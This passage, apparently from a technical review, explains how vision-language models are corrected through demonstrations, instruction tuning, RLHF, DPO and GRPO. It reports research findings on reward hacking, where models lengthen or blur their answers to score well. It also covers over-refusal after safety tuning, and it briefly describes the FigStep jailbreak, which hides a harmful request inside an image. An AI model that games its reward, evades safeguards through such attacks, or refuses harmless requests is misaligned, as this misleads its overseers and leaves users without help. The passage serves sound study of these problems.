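Correct labels may account for only part of such gains. In a separate experiment on recognising animals in wildlife-camera pictures, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues gave Gemini 49 additional images without labels. Its accuracy rose by 3.0 points when all the images showed the same kind of animal and by 6.5 points when they showed a mixture. Adding labels that Gemini had predicted raised accuracy by another 5.5 points. Showing the model what a dataset's pictures look like, and what kinds of answer are plausible, can evidently help. On satellite images, however, 49 unlabelled images of a single class lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

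The two open models in the 2024 study did not benefit from demonstrations. Some newer ones do, but usually from a much smaller number. In *Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-OneVision-7B was tested on a task that it could learn only from demonstrations. It scored zero without any, 56.9% with eight, 58.2% with 16 and 58.9% with 32, so going from eight to 32 added only two points. Wang and Li likewise found only modest gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when they increased the number from one to four.

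In the Princeton tests, the larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations, while InternVL3.5 and Qwen3.5 got worse after about 8 to 16. None of these newer tests used more than 64 demonstrations, so they do not show whether current open models would keep improving with hundreds, as Gemini did.

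## Correction by instruction tuning

Demonstrations mostly bring out abilities that a model already has, but instruction tuning can also add abilities that it lacks.

### How corrected answers change the weights

To correct the leg-counting error, a developer collects pictures such as the three-legged peacock, each with a question $Q$ and the right answer $A$. For each token $a_t$ of the right answer, the training program checks how probable the model considered that token, given the image, the question and the correct answer up to that point. The loss is

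$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(a_t\mid I,Q,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\big)$$

The sum covers only the response, which is standard practice according to *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025). If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the right answer, "3", the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set.

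The loss depends only on the model's answer. For an ordinary peacock, the model can answer correctly by recalling the usual number instead of counting, so training on thousands of such pictures would do little to correct this flaw. The training set has to include pictures for which recalling the usual number gives a wrong answer.

The developer also chooses which parts to train. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains only the connector between a vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a large language model. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trains the language model and freezes the encoder and connector.

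Many of these experiments use LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds their scaled product to $W$:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W$ stays fixed. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16,777,216 weights. With $r=16$, LoRA trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The 3D study uses this rank with $\alpha=32$, which doubles the product before it is added to $W$.

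### Questions about things that are not there

Early instruction data contained few examples where the correct answer was "no". *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with LRV-Instruction, a set of over 400,000 instructions with answers. GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the images, mostly from human descriptions of about 21 regions in each photograph. Some instructions are misleading. They mention an absent object, give a real object the wrong attribute, or change a fact such as a name or date, and the target answer corrects the mistake. Human annotators accepted 85% of the answers in a sample.

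The researchers trained only a linear layer of the connector in MiniGPT4, and fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl's language model with LoRA. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, both models improved most where the right answer was "no".

| Accuracy on MME | MiniGPT4 | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer is "yes" | 53% → 58% | 62% → 69% |
| Right answer is "no" | 54% → 68% | 55% → 78% |

For mPLUG-Owl, LRV-Instruction replaced a set of 150,000 instructions in the original training data, so the comparison changed both the amount of data and its content. A separate experiment shows more clearly that the misleading instructions mattered. A model trained without them got fewer than 10% of the misleading test questions right, and a model trained only on them got only 10% of the ordinary questions right. A model trained on equal numbers of ordinary and misleading instructions got 92% of the ordinary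 questions and over 80% of the misleading ones right.

Instruction tuning raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on POPE from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were random, but only from 60% to 65% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The tuning therefore helped less where a training prior was strongest. It also raised accuracy on GQA, a set of open-ended questions, from 41% to 64%. GQA's questions differ from the tuning instructions, but its photographs come from the same collection as LRV-Instruction's, and that collection overlaps with COCO, the source of POPE's images.

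Later datasets are often much smaller. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) builds instructions around altered versions of images and tests subsets of 50 to 2,000 images. POPE scores generally rise with more data and then level off. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) pairs images that differ by a small edit and trains the model to describe the difference.

Training on a related visual task is not enough to reduce hallucination. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), ordinary next-token training on RefCOCO, a dataset for locating the object that a phrase describes, lowered accuracy on POPE. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) reports that most methods for reducing hallucination, including its own, also make captions mention fewer of the objects that are present, an effect that POPE cannot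 measure.

### Training a model to decline

For unanswerable questions, the target answer is a refusal with a reason. He and Chen built a training set of 1,226 questions about natural photographs, about half of them unanswerable. They first removed questions whose wording alone revealed whether an answer was possible.

Their method, Rep2Act, trains the model to write a decision token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before its reasoning and answer. One of its additional losses acts on the model's scores for the two tokens, $v_A$ and $v_U$:

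$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=\max\big(0,\;\gamma-s\,(v_A-v_U)\big)$$

Here $s$ is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, so the loss reaches zero only when the right token leads the wrong one by at least $\gamma$. Another loss makes the correct reasoning and answer more probable after the right token than after the wrong one, which makes the model less likely to decide to abstain and then answer anyway.

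Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B made the right choice between answering and abstaining in 56.7% of cases. Supervised training with the decision token raised this to 76.7%, and the full method raised it to 86.3%. Most of that gain disappeared on other benchmarks. The share of right decisions, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions so that guessing gets 50%, rose from 52.3% to 56.1% on TUBench and from 53.2% to 53.5% on UNK-VQA. The large gains from fine-tuning on KoNA were also measured on test questions that resembled the training questions, so trained abstention may not carry over well to other kinds of questions.

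Safety training has carried over better. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, whose training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions with answers. The 1,023 harmless images are each paired with a safe request and an unsafe one, so the image alone does not determine whether the model should answer. Each of the other 977 images is harmful and has one instruction, with an answer that explains the problem.

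The table shows results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The FigStep attack hides a harmful request by writing it inside the picture. The last column uses harmless text questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Training data | Unsafe requests answered, harmless image | Harmful images answered | FigStep attacks that succeed | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
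| VLGuard only | 0.5% | 0.0% | not reported | 41.6% |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| Text-only safety data and 5,000 ordinary examples | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% | not reported |

Any reply without a standard refusal phrase counts as an answer in these scores, which could favour a model that has learned the phrases. But when human judges compared replies to unsafe requests, they also preferred the tuned model's in over 90% of comparisons.

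VLGuard contains no FigStep attacks, so the drop from 90.4% to zero shows generalisation. When the researchers removed all privacy examples from a 500-image version of the training set, the tuned model still refused every harmful privacy image. This is probably because the underlying language model had already learned to refuse harmful requests and had partly forgotten this during visual training. VLGuard may have mostly restored that ability, which would also explain why so few examples were enough.

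The ordinary examples prevented many needless refusals in LLaVA, but they may not work as well in other models. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) combined VLGuard with 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own training data. LLaVA stayed helpful, while InternVL2-8B became overdefensive and noticeably less helpful. The study attributes the difference to LLaVA's familiarity with the data. Familiarity may not fully explain it, since Zong and colleagues had found that ordinary text-only data worked about as well for LLaVA. The 2025 study's own method uses LoRA to train only the vision encoder. It also adds random noise to 70% of the training images, because noisy images can otherwise weaken a model's safeguards.

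### Answers that teach hallucination

Accurate target answers can still make a model worse if they mention details that it cannot distinguish in the image. Suppose a caption correctly mentions three limousines in the distance, but the model can distinguish only some vehicles. Training still pushes it to write "three limousines", so it may learn to guess such details.

Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested this with DOCCI, a collection of long human-written captions. Their method, KnowAda, turns each caption into questions and has the model answer each one several times. If $C$ answers are correct and $W$ are wrong, the difficulty is

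$$df=\frac{W}{C+W}$$

If a model gets the number of limousines wrong six times out of ten, that question has a difficulty of 0.6 for the model. In the main experiment, Gemini removed or generalised every detail with a difficulty above 0.2, so "three limousines" became "vehicles". The researchers then fine-tuned models on either the original or the edited captions. The table shows how human judges assessed the captions these models wrote for new DOCCI pictures.

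| Model | Wrong statements, original → edited training captions | Reference details covered, original → edited training captions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 33.4% → 17.1% | 48.1% → 31.8% |
| TinyLLaVA | 51.8% → 34.5% | 31.4% → 22.5% |
| PaliGemma | 20.4% → 18.3% | 43.2% → 38.9% |

The edited captions halved LLaVA-7B's errors but also cut detail by a third. Deleting sentences, or having Gemini simplify the captions without testing the model, gave a worse balance of accuracy and detail. Shorter captions therefore explain only part of the improvement. The human judgements covered only 20 images per model, although an automatic check with Gemini also found fewer errors for all three models.

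Newer models have the same problem. In *ReflectCAP* (2026), LoRA training on 9,647 of DOCCI's human captions made InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B substantially less accurate. Training on captions generated by the ReflectCAP method for the same pictures preserved accuracy and improved coverage. This improves on KnowAda's trade-off and suggests that the target captions need not be sparse, as long as they suit what the model can recognise.

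### Finding and training the faulty part

KnowAda finds the details that a model gets wrong, but not which part of the model causes the errors. Jing and colleagues tried to find this out for LLaVA-1.5. When they replaced the picture with a list of its objects, the language model's accuracy on POPE rose from about 85–87% to almost 100%, so they concluded that the encoder and connector cause most hallucinations. But this test is very easy because the list contains the answer. On questions about relations between objects, the 7B language model did worse with a correct text description (63.2%) than LLaVA did with the picture (67.6%).

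Jing and colleagues then trained the suspected parts. For the encoder, CLIP, GPT-4 inserted absent objects into correct captions or removed real ones, which produced hard negative captions. With $I$ as the image's vector and $T$ as a caption's vector, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image→text}}=-\log\frac{\exp(I\cdot T^+/\beta)}{\sum_{T\in\{T^+,T^-,T^{\text{neg}}\}}\exp(I\cdot T/\beta)}$$

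Here $T^+$ is the correct caption, $T^-$ stands for captions of other pictures, $T^{\text{neg}}$ stands for the altered captions, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. To lower the loss, the encoder has to place the picture closer to the correct caption than to one with an invented object. A second approach kept the encoder unchanged and added instructions to describe marked regions of a picture. A third approach trained the connector to bring each picture's vector closer to its caption's vector.

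| Accuracy, % | Original LLaVA-7B | Encoder trained | Region instructions | Connector trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random absent objects | 87.4 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| POPE, likely absent objects | 85.1 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 84.6 |
| The same test on NoCaps pictures | 74.8 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 75.1 |
| Attributes | 64.7 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 64.3 |
| Relations | 67.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| People and places | 78.4 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 83.9 |

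Most gains were small, but those from encoder training and region instructions were at least as large on NoCaps, whose pictures come from outside COCO. Connector training mainly helped on questions about people and places, which require connecting a picture to knowledge in the language model. Region instructions roughly matched or beat encoder training on most visual tests, and they don't require rebuilding the model around a new encoder.

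Other work changes the visual input more extensively. *PLANE* (2026) trains separate LoRA adapters in CLIP for objects, attributes and relations, and combines their outputs according to the question. In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), replacing CLIP with six encoders raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on POPE from 87.7% to 88.7%. A module that combines the encoders according to the image raised it to 89.5%.

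These modest gains would make sense if most of the missing information had already reached the language model. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested this on questions about colour, material and shape. When a model called a red traffic light green, for example, they used a detector to check whether its internal vectors for that part of the image still indicated "red". By their estimate, the right information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Allowing for mistakes by the detector, the figures were at least 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the detector had found the information as when it had not.

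The encoder and connector can still lose finer details. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) finds that connectors change 40–60% of the nearest neighbours among image vectors, and that lost information about small regions explains some wrong answers. Jing and colleagues had found almost no loss when they used the vectors to classify whole images, but classification requires much less detail.

The 3D study shows what training the language model alone can achieve. On its "color distribution" task, which shows a scene from two viewpoints, LoRA training on 800 examples raised the share of exactly correct answers from 3.0% to 68.6%. A separate detector using the connector's output got 65.0% right, so most of the necessary information was already available before training. The tuned model scored 66.8% on pictures with added axes, which it had not seen in training, but the improvement carried over only partly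 to other tasks. Humans averaged 93.3%.

### Counting and compositionality

Counting is the clearest case in which training added something that demonstrations did not. In the Princeton experiments, demonstrations had erratic effects on drawings with 8 to 16 shapes. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models on drawings with one to nine shapes. One version of each model learned to give the number directly, and another learned to write the coordinates of every object first. Both versions counted correctly on 93% to 100% of new drawings in the same range. The table shows accuracy on drawings with 10 to 18 shapes, more than in any of the training drawings.

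| Model | Untrained | Trained to give the number | Trained to point first | Trained to point, then a program counts the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.7% | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.4% | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 19.2% | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.8% | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

Models trained on the number alone thus learned to count mainly within the range they had practised. Those trained to point learned a procedure that also worked for larger numbers, although some located the shapes correctly and then miscounted their own list. Instructing untrained models to point lowered their accuracy, so the procedure had to be learned.

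The gains were smaller on photographs. When models trained on scenes with one to ten objects were tested on scenes with 11 to 20, counting the points gave 16% to 34% correct, compared with 2% to 8% before training. These results are only loosely comparable with those from demonstrations, because the models and drawings were different and training used far more examples. Since coloured shapes have no usual number, the experiment does not show whether a model trained this way would correctly count the legs of a three-legged peacock.

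Training on counting may help with other tasks. *Counting Circuits* (2026) trains three models only on counting and reports gains on unfamiliar counting images and on three general benchmarks, including one for mathematics with pictures.

The evidence is weaker for compositionality. The most encouraging result is InternVL3-2B's large gain on KoNA's false details, but that gain may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Jing and colleagues' hard negative captions changed only the objects mentioned, and they did not improve accuracy on relations.

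Many other results come from CLIP alone, without a language model to write answers. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that many of these methods train on COCO, which is also the source of the images and captions in SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++. Their gains on these benchmarks may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the data.

Retraining may not be the best option for a capable model. On Winoground, which requires matching two captions with the same words in different orders to two pictures, *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reaches 66.0% without changing any weights. The best earlier open model, which had been trained on preference pairs, scored 54.8%. But the newer method depends on a strong base model, so the difference does not show how much retraining that model would have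 helped.

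## Correction by preference training and reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning makes correct answers more probable, but it does not use the answers the model would have given, so a mistake such as "2" for the three-legged peacock becomes less likely only indirectly. Preference training and reinforcement learning also use wrong answers, often the model's own, and make them less probable.

### Training against a model of human judgements

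RLHF usually follows instruction tuning. The VLM writes two answers to the same image and question, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It is often a copy of the VLM that outputs a single number, $r(I,Q,A)$, instead of text. With $A^+$ for the preferred answer and $A^-$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(I,Q,A^+)-r(I,Q,A^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

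The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives "three legs" a score of 1.5 and "two legs" a score of 0.5, it assigns the human choice a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31.

In the last stage, the VLM answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the VLM's weights to maximise

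$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim p_\theta}\big[r(I,Q,A)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid I,Q)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid I,Q)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because, as *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) points out, even a good reward model only approximates what people prefer. If the VLM drifts too far, it may produce answers that score well but that people don't prefer.

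Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained the first VLM with this method, LLaVA-RLHF. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences. Annotators chose whichever of two answers had fewer hallucinations, and considered helpfulness only to break ties. The reinforcement learning stage used another 50,000 conversations and 22,000 questions with known answers.

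Their reward model often missed hallucinations, partly because it started as a copy of a VLM that hallucinated. The researchers therefore gave it facts about each image that the VLM did not receive, such as five human-written captions. If none of the captions mentions a bench, that is evidence against an answer that does. They also lowered the reward for longer answers and for wrong answers to questions with known answers.

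This "Fact-RLHF" raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of conversation and description graded by GPT-4, from 86.3 to 94.1. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions chosen because they made an earlier LLaVA hallucinate, the gain was smaller, from an average of 1.8 to 2.1 out of 6.

Reinforcement learning helped only partly in one example, where the models were asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle that had no rider. The instruction-tuned model answered "a man". LLaVA-RLHF answered that the motorcycle was parked and that the person's gender could not be determined from the image, but added that the rider could be a man or a woman.

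### Direct preference optimisation

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which the probability of each answer is $p_{\text{ref}}$ multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(I,Q,A)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(A\mid I,Q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A\mid I,Q)}+\beta\log Z(I,Q)$$

The rescaling factor $Z$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the VLM itself:

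$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(A^+\mid I,Q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A^+\mid I,Q)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(A^-\mid I,Q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A^-\mid I,Q)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has changed the log-ratio to +2 for "three legs" and −1 for "two legs". The first answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as in the starting model, and the second about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −ln σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

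The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.55, even though the correct answer would have become less probable.

### Human corrections and rankings

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to correct answers instead of choosing between them. Annotators rewrote only the hallucinated parts of 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, most often to objects, positions and numbers. Each corrected answer served as $A^+$ and its original as $A^-$, so the two differed mainly in accuracy.

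A variant of DPO then gave the corrected words more weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t\in\text{unchanged}}\log p(a_t)+\gamma\sum_{t\in\text{corrected}}\log p(a_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma=5$ and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones.

Human judges assessed 146 answers. The full recipe, which also included instruction tuning on VQAv2, reduced the share of answers with a hallucinated object from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 34.8% relative reduction reported in the study's abstract. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a smaller relative reduction.

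The study also tested whether models hallucinate objects because they are typical of a scene, such as a person in a street. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate for common objects averaged 21.8% over all images and 31.0% in scenes where those objects are typical. RLHF-V's rates were 3.9% and 5.6%. Yu and colleagues take RLHF-V's smaller increase, 1.7 points instead of 9.2, as evidence that it over-generalises less. But typical scenes raise the rate by about 43% in both models, so the increase is smaller in points because RLHF-V hallucinates less overall.

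Later work collected many more judgements. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built a set of 120,000 pairs covering images, videos and safety, compared with 1,400 to 16,000 examples in the main human-labelled preference sets for hallucination listed in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025). More than 50 annotators spent two months ranking answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote a correct answer if every answer to a question was poor, and added deliberate mistakes to one if all were good.

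Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to write a critique before giving its score. They then used DPO with a larger $\beta$ for pairs whose scores were further apart. The table shows some results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour, average of several tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Wins against other models in conversation (WildVision) | 15.2% | 37.2% |
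| Captions with an invented object (CHAIR) | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| POPE accuracy, likely absent objects | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| MMHal-Bench score, out of 6 | 3.22 | 4.08 |

Training greatly improved safety and conversation but hardly reduced hallucination. The MMHal-Bench score rose by 0.86, but just as many answers contained a hallucination as before, so GPT-4o, the grader, must have scored the answers higher for other qualities.

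### Feedback from AI judges

Human rankings take a lot of time. In MM-RLHF, annotators needed more than eight minutes on average for a question with long answers. But AI judges are not always good enough to replace human annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was poor at scoring the answers. Their reward model ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when it received critiques written by people, well above its accuracy with its own critiques, so finding the errors seems to be harder than weighing them.

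*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes errors easier to find by splitting each answer into separate claims. An open model judges each claim as a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and the answer loses a point for every claim the model judges false. The VLM being trained generates both answers in a pair, with identical settings but different random seeds, so they tend to have the same style.

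The table compares sources of judgements. Without preference training, 54.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained an invented object.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Descriptions with an invented object after training |
|---|---|---|
| 34B open model, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 34B open model, whole answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 12B open model, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V (existing dataset) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

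Using the open model to judge whole answers was almost useless, but using it to judge single claims produced better training data than GPT-4V did. The GPT-4V dataset also used different answers, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

With more data and several rounds of training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object fell to 10.5%, below the judge's 12.6%. A judge can evidently help train a model that hallucinates less than the judge does, perhaps because checking a claim is easier than writing a description without mistakes. In a second experiment, a 12-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, and the share with an invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

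These percentages cover only common objects in COCO photographs. When people checked for all kinds of hallucination, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that contained one fell from 67.1% to 44.5%.

### Corrections that the model would not write

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, offer a reason why preference pairs from the model itself work well. If the starting model gives the preferred answer almost no probability, DPO can hardly teach it. If that probability is zero, any model that gives the answer a positive probability incurs an infinite KL penalty.

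Real language models give every text some probability, so the practical problem is that DPO's updates can shrink before the model becomes likely to write the correction. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at 0.5. Suppose GPT-4V writes a correction of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.10 under the starting model, and the first updates raise each probability to 0.16. The log-ratio is then 100 × ln 1.6 ≈ 47. With $\beta=0.1$ and no change to the rejected answer, the margin is 4.7, so the factor falls to about 0.01. The pair now has almost no effect on training, although the model is still very unlikely to write the correction.

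By this argument, corrections written by people or GPT-4V are often too unlike the model's own writing, and mistakes inserted into correct answers are not the ones the model makes. Comparing two of the model's own answers avoids both problems but cannot correct a hallucination that appears in both answers.

Yang and colleagues therefore add a supervised step before DPO. GPT-4V corrects the model's answers with as few changes as possible, and the researchers then use LoRA to fine-tune the model on these corrections and the dataset's reference answers. With this method and 4,800 examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER, a benchmark with detailed object labels, was 13.26% lower than with the best earlier method, which used 16,000 examples.

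The argument might also explain why MM-RLHF reduced hallucination so little, since its answers came from larger models. But the reason might instead be that the dataset covers many subjects besides hallucination, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

More recent methods also tend to train on the model's own answers. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), for example, trains a model on preference pairs made by correcting its answers.

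### Preferences learned without the image

Preference pairs are meant to teach a model to check its answers against the image, but the model can instead learn to prefer answers only because they have a more careful tone or name more plausible objects. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested this by training Bunny-3B, a small open VLM, on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have been slightly better.

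Their method, mDPO, adds pairs in which only the image differs. The loss compares the preferred answer's log-ratio for the original image $I^+$ with its log-ratio for a less suitable image $I^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(A^+\mid I^+,Q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A^+\mid I^+,Q)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(A^+\mid I^-,Q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A^+\mid I^-,Q)}\right)$$

The question and answer are identical on both sides, so the model can lower this loss only by using the picture. For the peacock, training would make "three legs" more probable given the full picture than given a crop that cuts off the legs.

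A third loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(A^+\mid I^+,Q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A^+\mid I^+,Q)})$, discourages the model from making the preferred answer less probable, which ordinary DPO allows.

| Measure | Before | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, descriptions with an invented object | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% |
| Bunny-3B, real objects mentioned (AMBER) | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Bunny-3B, questions about absent objects, score out of 6 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 4.17 |
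| LLaVA-1.5-7B, descriptions with an invented object | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects mentioned (AMBER) | 51.8% | 55.1% | 52.4% |

The image pairs account for most of the gain. Without them, 40.3% of Bunny-3B's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 34.3% without the third loss. A random crop of less than 20% worked best as $I^-$, whereas an unrelated photograph gave 40.7%, presumably because it is too easy to tell apart from the original. An edited picture of a two-legged peacock would be even closer to the original, but Wang and colleagues did not test edited images.

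In the RLHF-V study, randomly cropping training images increased hallucination because the target answer could then mention something outside the crop. This mismatch is useful in mDPO because the loss treats the cropped image as the wrong one.

The improvement on questions about absent objects is striking because demonstrations hardly helped with false details in KoNA. However, it was measured on only 12 questions in MMHal-Bench. Bunny-3B's scores for attributes and comparisons fell slightly.

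Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *P²-DPO* that existing preference pairs still often have little to do with the image. In their method, the model generates its own pairs, designed to train it to perceive the image closely.

### Longer, shorter and vaguer answers

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when training raises the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. Models often do this by writing longer answers. When Sun and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model without the added facts and penalties, the VLM's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. They attribute this to longer answers, which received higher rewards without being more accurate.

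Longer answers also give a model more chances to hallucinate. Zheng, Qian and colleagues, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found that invented objects tend to appear late in an answer, but they argue that length itself is not the cause. When they cropped images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details, the invented objects appeared earlier. They think the model runs out of things it can recognise but keeps writing so that the answer seems complete. If so, a reward for complete descriptions could encourage invention even in fairly short answers.

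DPO can have the opposite bias, toward shorter answers. Its implied reward is a sum over tokens, so small losses add up in a long answer. Suppose an answer of 20 tokens has an average log-ratio of −0.10 per token and one of 60 tokens has an average of −0.05. The totals are −2 and −3, so the shorter answer gets the higher reward despite its worse average. RLAIF-V divides the reward by the number of tokens when using it to choose among several answers. It also removes training pairs until the preferred and rejected answers differ in average length by less than one word.

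Short or evasive answers can also score well on some benchmarks. Sun and colleagues warn of this for MMHal-Bench and recommend using LLaVA-Bench alongside it.

A model can also avoid mistakes by becoming vaguer, as LLaVA-7B did after training on KnowAda's edited captions. The mDPO version of Bunny-3B hallucinated much less but also mentioned fewer real objects, so some of its improvement may come from describing less. This trade-off is avoidable, since LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage of real objects did not fall.

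### Rewards from checked answers

If a question has a known answer, a program can score the VLM's response instead of a reward model. In the standard form that *HopChain* (2026) describes, the VLM writes its reasoning and a final answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The VLM cannot raise this reward by changing the length or style of its response, but it can still be rewarded for a lucky guess.

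The usual training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer each question several times. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward $r_i$ compared with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Suppose two of eight answers to the peacock question are "3", the correct answer, and the rest are "2". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If all eight answers are "2", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct a training prior only if the model already sometimes gives the grounded answer.

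In *Not All Prompts Are Equal*, Yue, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a larger model rewrite unproductive questions, for example by adding a hint. Qwen3-VL-2B trained this way reached 59.1% accuracy on geometry problems with diagrams, compared with 55.4% with ordinary GRPO. The larger model had the correct answers when it wrote the hints.

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to hallucination. Its dataset, ITHV, has 2,728 questions that ask a model to check, correct or answer something about a picture. Five people judged each source claim within 20 seconds. The researchers call a false claim obvious if at least four of them recognised it as false, and elusive if at most two did or if three did but slowly.

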